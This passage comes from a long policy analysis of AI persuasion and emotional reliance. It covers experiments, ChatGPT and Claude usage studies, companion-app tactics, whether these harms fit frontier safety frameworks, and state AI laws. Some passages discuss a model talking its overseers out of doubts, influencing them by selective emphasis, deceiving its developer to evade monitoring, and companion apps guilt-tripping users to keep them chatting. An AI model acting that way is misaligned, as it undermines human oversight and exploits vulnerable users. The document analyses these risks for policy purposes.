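| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers coached them by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement afterwards was too small to rule out chance.

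The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. This is a reason to doubt that the AI would have the same lead in a spoken conversation, where no one could take in claims that quickly.

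In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The September follow-up was not part of the researchers' registered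 plan, so it deserves a little less weight than the main results.

### What this means for elections

A shift of 12.9 points measures movement on a scale of agreement, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. In the 2026 study, 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. But these were single policies, on which many people have no firm view. Voters may be much more attached to a party or candidate, and Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect on candidate choice may differ.

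A campaign would also have to get people to talk to its chatbot. The researchers paid their participants, whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Most voters would stop long before that. If a campaign in a region with a million voters persuaded 20,000 of them to have such a conversation, and one in 20 of those changed their vote, it would gain 1,000 votes, which would matter only in a very close race. Its rivals could use the same technology to win some of them back.

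Although the effect fades, a campaign can time its persuasion for the week before an election, so opinions that drift back within ten months can still affect the vote.

The difficulty of reaching voters largely disappears if the persuader is a chatbot they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics, so a developer that tilted the answers, deliberately or by accident, would not need to recruit anyone. Each conversation might have only a small effect, and nobody knows whether these effects would add up over several years or each fade away. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research, and it is probably the most important one for judging the political danger.

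The two studies show that the ability OpenAI worried about in 2023 now well exceeds an ordinary person's, at least in writing and for a short time. Neither study measured votes, so neither can show that a chatbot has changed the result of an election.

### What it means for fraud

The donation experiment is the closest of these studies to fraud, since a machine persuaded people to give money away. But it's still far from fraud, because the charity was real and no one could lose more than £1. Someone about to send their savings to a stranger has far more reason to stop and think, and a bank or a relative may step in.

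An average effect is also a poor guide to the harm from fraud, because a criminal needs to deceive only a small share of targets. If a criminal used a chatbot to contact a million people and one in 10,000 lost £5,000, the 100 victims would lose £500,000 in total. An experiment with a few thousand participants could easily miss a success rate that low.

A fraudster does not need an AI that beats world champions. OpenAI recognised in 2023 that even a moderately persuasive model could give scammers a large, cheap workforce. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a shortage of human workers has held back scams and personalised campaigns until now. On this view, even the deliberately slowed AI, which only matched the debaters, would be worrying.

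Their participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. The arguments were about policy, and people may be more alert when a stranger asks for their bank details. But the result suggests that a victim's suspicion is weak protection against a fluent and confident chatbot.

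### Heavy use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of reliance in 2025, and much of the later research builds on them. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,076 users and used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user asking for support or expressing affection. They focused on ChatGPT's voice mode because they expected speech to encourage more emotional use than text.

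Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed most of the cues of emotional use, while a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users' behaviour barely changed, though some became more emotional with ChatGPT and others less so. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these changes came from the model or from something else in the user's life, such as a divorce.

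The second study was a randomised trial, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

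By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. Those who used ChatGPT the most were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it.

The trial can't establish that heavy use causes harm, because the researchers chose which voice and topics people got, but people chose how long to talk. A man whose marriage is breaking up may use ChatGPT more because he is lonely. The average changes are also hard to interpret. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether participants would have become less lonely without it.

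The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, so comparing the types could have shown a causal effect. In the first report, people who used a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment may bias the comparison, because the type of chatbot may affect how long people talk to it. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant overall effect of either the type of chatbot or the type of conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more still tended to have worse outcomes, as did people who trusted it more or were more attracted to it.

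This result is relevant to OpenAI's emotional reliance test, which checks how a model replies. If a noticeably warmer voice made no measurable difference over four weeks, the model's manner may matter less than how much time people spend with it. But four weeks is short, and the researchers did not test the kind of reply that OpenAI's policy forbids.

### Companion apps

Reliance should be easier to find in apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner than in ChatGPT. Most of the evidence on these apps is again correlational. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to users who are extremely attached to them, includes a survey of this research. Several of the studies it covers associate companion use with more loneliness on average and find a subgroup whose dependence deepens. Others find no net harm, and in one of them chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as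 human contact did.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of an AI companion to lower well-being, and connects the two through reduced contact with other people. This pattern could arise if chatbots were replacing friends, or if people whose friendships were already failing turned to chatbots. A study that predicts one of these measures from another can't by itself rule out the second explanation.

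An experiment can rule it out because chance decides who uses the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. They found no significant effect of the chatbot on people's social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, but the researchers did not randomly assign that perception. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), adds that at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

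These trials are the best evidence that chatbots don't make the average user lonely or dependent within a few weeks, but they provide little evidence about rare cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of a serious attachment. If the same share develop one, a trial with 183 people would probably include no such users, and one with 981 would include one or two. The people at greatest risk may also be the least likely to sign up, or may already be heavy users before a study begins.

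Firmer evidence shows that manipulation can keep people talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional tactics when a user tried to say goodbye. Some made the user feel guilty about leaving, and others hinted at what the user would miss. The tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. The study therefore shows that the tactics cause longer conversations, but it doesn't show whether those conversations lead to lost friendships or poorer health.

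### What users report

Users describe harms that an average can hide. Participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describe turning to AI companions more and more for reassurance and advice. One felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". The researchers found 25 instances of emotional dependence occurring alongside harm to the person's relationships or feelings. *CoMPASS* cites an analysis in which members of an online community for people with AI partners described grief when a company replaced the model they were attached to.

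In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, however, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts or had ended those thoughts.

Accounts like these show that something can happen, or at least that people sincerely believe it did. They can't show how often it happens, since people with dramatic stories are more likely to tell them, or what would have happened without the app. The person with no one else to talk to might have been just as isolated, and some of the students might have found help elsewhere. The same caution applies to the deaths that families have blamed on chatbots in lawsuits, where the two sides will have to argue over the cause.

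### Anthropic's study of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read a user's messages.

The researchers were looking for "disempowerment", meaning that a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mostly measured potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They also measured four conditions, including attachment and dependency, that might make the outcomes more likely. The table gives the rates Anthropic published for severe cases.

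| What the classifiers looked for | Severe cases, as a share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User in a vulnerable state | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

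The criteria for a severe case were strict. A user with severe attachment might say they don't know who they are without the AI, and a user with severe dependency might say they can't get through the day without it. When the researchers also included moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those about software.

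Some users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. The classifiers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and against their own values in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). In one common pattern, a user sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then regretted sending it.

Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as likely underestimates, since people who regret something may never come back to tell the chatbot. That is reasonable, but classifier mistakes could also make the figures too high. In the validation, more than 95% of the classifiers' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential, so rating even a small share of moderate cases as severe would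 noticeably inflate the severe rate.

Users usually took part willingly. They asked Claude what to do, or whether they were in the right, and Claude told them. This is closer to reliance than to manipulation, because no one was trying to steer them.

User ratings would not have exposed the problem. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when people appeared to have acted against their values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. This helps explain OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in 2025, since the company had relied on users' approval.

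In the same sample of rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic could not say why. People may have begun to discuss more personal subjects with Claude, or the kind of user who leaves a rating may have changed.

### How many ChatGPT users are attached to it

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people. By September 2026, ChatGPT reportedly had 1.2 billion weekly users. The same rate would now give 1.8 million people, but no one has shown that the rate stayed the same. OpenAI changed its models several times between those dates, and it had warned from the start that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

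OpenAI's figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 1 in 1,200, although both are about attachment. OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations, so one very attached person who talks to Claude ten times a day would appear many times in Anthropic's data. Anthropic's definition of a severe case also seems stricter than OpenAI's "potentially heightened".

A weekly count doesn't show how long the attachment lasts. If the same 1.2 million people show signs of it every week, a fairly small group of ChatGPT users has a lasting problem. If most of them are different people each week, many more users are affected over a year, but perhaps only during a difficult period.

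The estimate also doesn't measure harm that ChatGPT caused. OpenAI found that another 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among hundreds of millions of people, many would be suicidal, psychotic or manic even if ChatGPT didn't exist. Nobody could be attached to ChatGPT if it didn't exist, but a user who is attached to it may be otherwise well, or may have been isolated for years before trying it.

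### Why rare cases are hard to count

OpenAI warns that its detectors produce false positives, and it compares the detectors to tests for a rare disease. The table illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example. It assumes that 1,500 people in a group of a million users are unhealthily attached to ChatGPT, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags either 0.1% or 1% of everyone else.

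| | Wrongly flags 0.1% of other users | Wrongly flags 1% of other users |
|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| True cases missed | 150 | 150 |
| People wrongly flagged | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about 43% | about 88% |

In the second case, the detector is right about 99% of healthy users, yet nearly nine in ten of the people it flags are healthy. Healthy users are so much more common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the true cases.

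The same arithmetic affects the estimate of 1.2 million. OpenAI has not said how accurate its detector is, or whether it corrected the 0.15% for errors, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Suppose 0.15% is simply the share of users who were flagged. If the detector found 90% of true cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, only about 560 people in a million would be attached, or roughly 445,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users. The published figure would then be nearly three times too high. If the detector wrongly flagged no one but missed half the true cases, the real number would be 2.4 million, twice the published figure.

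How much these errors matter depends on what a company does when its detector flags a user. If ChatGPT only suggests a break, a mistaken flag briefly irritates a healthy user, and the detector may still be worth having even if most of its flags are wrong. If OpenAI restricted flagged users' accounts or contacted their families, it would do so to about seven healthy users for every one who needed help.

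## Do these harms meet the tests applied to biology and cyber?

OpenAI has said that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for a Tracked Category, but it has not shown how persuasion measures against each criterion. It doesn't appear to have applied the criteria to emotional reliance.

Three cases need separate answers. The first is mass political manipulation, in which a party or foreign government uses chatbots to mislead millions of voters. The second is manipulation of a few people with great power or access, such as a defence minister or an engineer who guards an AI company's models. The third is emotional reliance, in which many users become attached to a chatbot and some are seriously harmed as a result.

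| Criterion | Mass political manipulation | Manipulation of a few powerful people | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severe | Only if it leads to mass casualties or huge financial losses | Yes | Unknown |
| Net new | Yes for small groups, less so for states | Partly | Doubtful |
| Measurable | Partly | Poorly | Partly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Disputed | Yes, in the worst cases | Probably not |

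The risks OpenAI does track don't fit every criterion perfectly either, so a fair comparison should be no stricter with persuasion than OpenAI was with those risks.

### Plausible

Plausibility is the easiest criterion to meet, because a chain of causes can be plausible even if the harm has never happened. OpenAI acknowledges that a company may need significant safeguards against harms that "have never been realized".

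As an example of mass manipulation, suppose chatbots persuade a million people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic. If the disease kills one in 500 of them, and the vaccine would have saved those who died, the manipulation has caused 2,000 deaths. As an example of targeted manipulation, suppose a model uses false intelligence to convince a defence minister during a border crisis that the other side is about to attack. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that eight experts found most scenarios of targeted manipulation realistic but disagreed about which were riskiest.

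Emotional reliance could also lead to a death. A user might drift away from his friends, have only the chatbot to turn to in a crisis, and then harm himself. This would be a tragedy for one family, but it is harder to say whether many such cases together would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Severe

The vaccine campaign would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but a stolen election would not unless violence or economic collapse followed. An economist might blame a bad government for hundreds of billions of dollars in lost growth, but would struggle to show that a chatbot had put that government in power.

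The minister's war would clearly qualify. But a spy who used a chatbot to win over the minister would fall outside OpenAI's Research Category for long-range autonomy. That category includes social engineering, but OpenAI limits it to models that act without human direction and carry out a threat serious enough to count as High, such as a cyberattack.

Whether emotional reliance meets the tests depends on whether separate injuries can be added together. OpenAI's definition refers to thousands of people and doesn't require a single event to hurt them all. Its cybersecurity category also relies on adding separate harms together. One danger at the High threshold is a model that increases the "volume of existing cyberattacks", and few of those attacks would be catastrophic individually.

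OpenAI's October 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million people showed signs of attachment to ChatGPT. For 2,000 of them to suffer a grave injury because of it, the rate would have to be one in 600. If OpenAI's detector overcounted and the true number was 445,000, the rate would have to be about one in 220, and if there were 2.4 million attached users, it would have to be one in 1,200.

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real rate. It could be one in 600, one in 60,000 (20 injuries) or zero. OpenAI's definition sets no time limit. If ChatGPT gravely injured 400 attached users a year, the total would reach 2,000 in five years, although no single year would look like a catastrophe.

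A rate of one in 600 would be very hard to detect. Suppose that 1% of attached users would attempt suicide in a given year without ChatGPT, and that attachment raised this rate to about 1.17%. Researchers would need to compare about 60,000 attached users with 60,000 similar unattached people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trials so far have been far too small for that. The lack of proof that reliance causes severe harm is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't.

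Adding up injuries can make almost any popular product look catastrophic. Road traffic kills more than a million people worldwide every year, and governments respond with seat belts, crash tests and recalls, not with the kind of controls they place on dangerous pathogens. The total is useful for deciding how much effort a problem deserves, but much less useful for deciding what kind of rules it needs. A carmaker can recall a model after the first accidents, which nobody can do with a virus. Even if reliance met the test of severity, it would also have to cause harm that nobody could stop in time.

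### Net new

By 2021, the year OpenAI uses as its baseline, governments had long been running mass propaganda and advertisers could show different messages to different groups on social media, but neither could cheaply hold a conversation with every voter.

Even without AI, a rich organisation could pay people to manipulate voters on a mass scale. Talking to a million voters for 14 minutes each, a typical length in the 2026 persuasion experiments, would take human canvassers about 233,000 hours. At £15 an hour, this would cost £3.5 million, which a foreign government could easily afford. AI shifted opinions nearly twice as far as professional canvassers did in those experiments, so it would improve on what a state can already buy, but it would give ten extremists with little money an ability they could never have had before. The criterion covers both cost and type of attacker, so mass manipulation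 by small groups probably meets it.

A more basic difference from older propaganda may be that AI needs fewer people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that earlier technologies, such as the printing press, still needed people to create and spread ideas, whereas AI could gradually replace people in both roles. A government that used chatbots for propaganda would need far fewer writers who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

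The answer may also change as models improve. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested models for persuasion and manipulation, among other frontier risks, and found recent reasoning models significantly more capable in this area than earlier generations. Even if OpenAI was right in April 2025 that persuasion didn't qualify, it would need to check again.

Spies and fraudsters have long manipulated people with access to secrets, but they can work on only a few targets at a time. A chatbot could approach everyone at once, which is new. If it approached 1,000 employees and had an independent one in 500 chance of fooling each of them, it would have about an 86% chance of fooling at least one. The real chance would be lower, because the first employee to report the approach could warn the others.

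The case that emotional reliance meets these tests is weaker. People were already becoming attached to Replika and other companion apps before 2021. Today's models hold much better conversations and have far more users, but nobody has shown that they cause a kind or amount of harm that the older apps could not.

### Measurable

Even OpenAI's biology tests track the potential for severe harm imperfectly. They can show whether a model gives useful advice at each stage of making a weapon, but real attacks are too rare to check the scores against. An attack also depends on materials, manual skill and someone's willingness to kill. The model's answers don't show any of these, so experts have to judge how much the advice would matter.

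A low score is still useful. If a model can't explain why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, a novice who depends on it will probably remain stuck. Cybersecurity tests more closely resemble real misuse, because a model that breaks into a well-protected system has already done much of what an attacker would do.

Persuasion tests are further from the harm, since a volunteer's change of opinion is several steps away from a vote and any damage the vote might do. For targeted manipulation, an average from thousands of volunteers is of little use in predicting how one minister would respond. A more realistic test could build on the fake phishing emails that many companies already send their staff to see who clicks. With its employees' consent, an AI developer could have a model spend several weeks trying to talk them into breaking a security rule. This would measure the relevant behaviour, though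 only in one company's staff.

For reliance, OpenAI's test scores only the model's replies, so it can't show how many people come to harm.

OpenAI already tracks a risk that is hard to measure, AI self-improvement. It describes this risk as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" whose consequences are hard to predict. One sign that a model has reached the Critical threshold is that it has already produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the usual time, and can keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration would be well under way before anyone could confirm it.

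OpenAI could answer that it can at least test a model's research skills directly, and that these skills would drive the acceleration. This is a fair distinction, but one of degree. Persuasion is hard to measure, which is a good reason to study it before setting thresholds for it, but not to leave it off the list.

### Instantaneous or irremediable

Targeted manipulation can do damage as suddenly as a cyberattack. If false intelligence leads a minister to order a missile launch, learning the truth an hour later may not help. Mass manipulation and emotional reliance usually take much longer to do harm.

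A harm that builds slowly can still meet this criterion, which concerns what people can do once the severe outcome has occurred. Climate change develops over decades, but nobody can quickly undo it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the comparison with climate change to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive, without a sudden takeover. It contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources, with "accumulative" risks, where smaller problems weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

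Her main example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack on power grids blacks out three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments need to cooperate, but they are busy with their own crises, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

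In this scenario, manipulation makes it harder to recover from a disaster that something else caused. A test that counted only deaths directly caused by persuasion would leave out this contribution.

No single model causes the collapse, so a developer could not test for it before a release. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that such a process is too complex to predict by arguing that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring of warning signs. She acknowledges that researchers still have to identify those signs, so her argument makes slow catastrophe more plausible but does not provide a way to measure it.

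Kulveit and colleagues explain in more detail why people might fail to correct a slow harm. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have less reason to listen to voters. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the trend harder to reverse.

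Chatbots could contribute to this in two ways. AI companions may become popular because they can offer more affection and patience than most people can get from one another. AI could also find new ways to exploit human weaknesses before societies develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies" to the old ones, such as the suspicion with which people now treat spam. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would be less able to change course if a society full of AI companions turned out to be bad, though they don't think it necessarily would be.

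The natural reply is that slow harm gives people time to act. If chatbots made their users lonelier every year, parents would complain, researchers would publish their findings and politicians would propose laws. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a version of this argument against both papers, saying they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI. People often push back when they feel something is limiting their freedom. Jedlička expects attachment to AI to lead some people to defend the machines they are close to and others to rebel against them.

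He makes a smooth slide into disaster seem unlikely, but he doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. He notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also warns that societies' past success in correcting their mistakes may reflect survivorship bias, and that they may be less lucky with AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper about the world around 2049, is more pessimistic. It argues that institutions could come to treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay and remove it, after which nobody would be able to object.

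Recent experience mostly supports the more optimistic view. OpenAI quickly withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, and the effects of political persuasion in the 2026 experiments largely faded. But some people grieved when a company replaced a model they loved, and such users might oppose a correction meant to protect them.

Whether mass political manipulation meets the criterion depends on what the winner does with power. Voters can usually remove a bad government at the next election, but not if that government has abolished elections. Deaths linked to emotional reliance can't be undone either, but a company that learns of the first few can change its chatbot before there are thousands. Reliance therefore probably fails the criterion, as long as someone is tracking the deaths.

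### The case for leaving these harms out

Making persuasion a Research Category would take little attention away from biology. Companies have limited time and attention for preventing catastrophes, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta as wanting to focus on the most urgent outcomes "rather than spreading efforts" across many theoretical risks. For a Research Category, OpenAI would have to work out how persuasion could cause severe harm, develop better tests, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group would receive the results and consider whether to change the company's practices. OpenAI already studies persuasion, so much of this would be a duty to report on existing work.

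Another argument is that nobody knows where to put the thresholds. OpenAI could now replace its vague "country-wide change agent" with a comparison to expert human persuaders, since researchers have tested models against them. But AI models have already beaten elite debaters in written conversation, and no catastrophe has followed. A threshold at that level would have been a poor predictor of severe harm, unless the harm is building up unseen. Supporters of inclusion need a threshold that reflects consequences as well as skill.

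Persuasion also lacks a single dangerous act to block. A model can refuse to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, but no single sentence turns a friendly conversation into a harmful dependence, and one political message rarely matters. However, OpenAI's safeguards for High models allow for monitoring as well as refusals, to catch malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". This could detect a network of accounts deceiving voters, but it would work less well for reliance, where there may be no malicious user to catch.

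Another objection is that any safeguard would have to leave legitimate persuasion alone. A company could forbid manipulation and still let its model argue for a vaccine. But models persuade people mainly with facts and arguments, so a ban on manipulative techniques would protect people's autonomy without removing much of the model's political influence. This makes the objection more serious, because to reduce that influence the company would have to restrict honest argument too.

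People who take slow catastrophes seriously don't necessarily want developers to manage them with release thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work on gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream of the model, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks but a network of monitoring bodies for accumulative ones, much as financial regulators watch for weaknesses across the banking system. Those bodies would still need information that only developers have, such as how many users show signs of attachment and whether that number is rising.

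### The case for including them

No human persuader has the reach of a popular chatbot. A political bias could spread as quickly as the faulty GPT-4o update did. Copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistake everywhere, unlike human advisers with different opinions. Central control also makes the mistake easier to fix, as OpenAI showed when it restored the old model. But this is more reassuring about accidents that people notice than about a subtle bias, or one that the company wants to keep.

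A better argument for including persuasion is that a model could use it on the people who run the other safeguards. Someone has to read the biology results, decide whether a model is safe and switch it off if necessary. A model that could talk those people out of their doubts would weaken protection against every risk on OpenAI's list. Persuasion therefore fits well in OpenAI's Research Categories, which were created partly for abilities that don't directly cause severe harm but could undermine the safeguards against it.

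OpenAI can answer that it already studies deception under Undermining Safeguards, so a separate category would duplicate the work. This argument is largely convincing for a model acting on its own behalf. But that category concerns what a model does to the safeguards placed on it, so it would not clearly cover an outsider who used a chatbot to manipulate a member of the Safety Advisory Group. A test for deception could also miss a model that influenced its overseers without lying, by choosing which true facts to emphasise.

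Commercial incentives are another reason for firm rules, because a company's internal process is least reliable when the safer decision would lose it customers. No AI company makes money from biological attacks, but a company can profit from a chatbot that people find hard to leave or that is good at selling things. Users may even reward the behaviour that harms them, as the ratings in Anthropic's study suggest.

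This is a strong argument for rules that a company can't easily waive, but it doesn't require calling the harm catastrophic. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework itself and removed persuasion from it when it chose to. Companies also have some commercial reasons to protect users, since lawsuits and bad publicity are expensive. The incentive problem is worst where the harm is hard to trace to the product, as it often is with reliance. It is mildest for targeted manipulation, because no company wants an outsider to manipulate its security staff.

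### Where manipulation and reliance differ

A framework based on capability thresholds makes most sense when more capable models are more dangerous. This seems broadly true of manipulation, since newer models are better at persuading people and a determined attacker would use the best one available. The link between capability and danger is much less clear for reliance. A simple chatbot can be warm enough for a lonely person to become attached to it, and a more capable model may be better at noticing this and encouraging the person to call a friend.

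Manipulation of a few powerful people is the strongest candidate for the framework. The harm could be enormous and sudden, and the main obstacle to including it is that nobody can yet measure the risk well. OpenAI set up its Research Categories partly for capabilities with this problem, so its decision to leave persuasion out of them is hard to justify in this case.

The answer for mass political manipulation depends more on values, because OpenAI would have to decide whether serious damage to democracy counts as severe harm, and experiments can't settle that. If OpenAI did count it, as Google and the EU do, there would also be a good case for making mass political manipulation a Research Category. Better evidence on how long the effects last, and whether they change votes, could then show whether the risk deserved a threshold.

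The most important missing fact about reliance is how many people come to serious harm because of their attachment. But even proof that 2,000 people had been gravely injured might not make reliance meet OpenAI's criteria, because the company could still change ChatGPT to prevent further injuries. That proof would justify an urgent repair, as brake failures in a car would. Repair would be harder if people became attached to models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, because the developer could not update or withdraw the copies they already had.

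## How does the law divide catastrophic risk from harm to users?

California has divided the subject between two AI laws. SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, deals with catastrophes that the most advanced models might cause. SB 243, signed on 13 October, deals with chatbots that people treat as companions. Other states have made a similar division. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) reports that some are considering bills on frontier models while others concentrate on uses such as companion chatbots and mental health treatment.

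### Three state laws on catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. These figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but two further conditions narrow the law. All of the harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

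- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that earns less does not have to publish a framework, even if many people become attached to its companion app.

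Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that lawmakers replaced the RAISE Act's original definition with California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which closely tracks the definitions in both laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
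|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

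In December 2026, therefore, only California's law was in force.

### Could manipulation or reliance qualify?

Some manipulation could count as a catastrophic risk under California's law. The law's list of crimes includes "theft by false pretense", which means getting people to hand over property by lying to them. If a model acting without meaningful human oversight tricked a bank's staff into transferring more than $1 billion, that would meet the definition. It probably would not if a criminal gang directed the model at every step. Google treats manipulation as misuse by people, so its manipulation threshold fits the gang case rather than the case where the model acts alone.

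SB 53 also covers a model that manipulates its own developer. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The deception counts even if nobody is hurt, but not if it happens during a test designed to provoke it.

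The law covers almost no political manipulation. Its list of crimes does not include misleading voters, and an election can be stolen without injuring anyone or damaging property. If a chatbot campaign persuaded people to refuse a vaccine and 2,000 of them died as a result, the law would probably not cover that either, because spreading false medical claims is not on the list.

Emotional reliance is even further from the definition. It harms people separately, over months or years, so it is hard to point to a single incident. A lawyer might argue that releasing one badly designed update was a single incident, but the update would still have to do something on the list. California treats encouraging a suicide as a different crime from murder, so a chatbot that encouraged 51 people to kill themselves would probably not meet the definition.

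### Why the wording of a framework matters in law

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and reviews them before releasing a model, but the law lets the company decide what the thresholds and safeguards are. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

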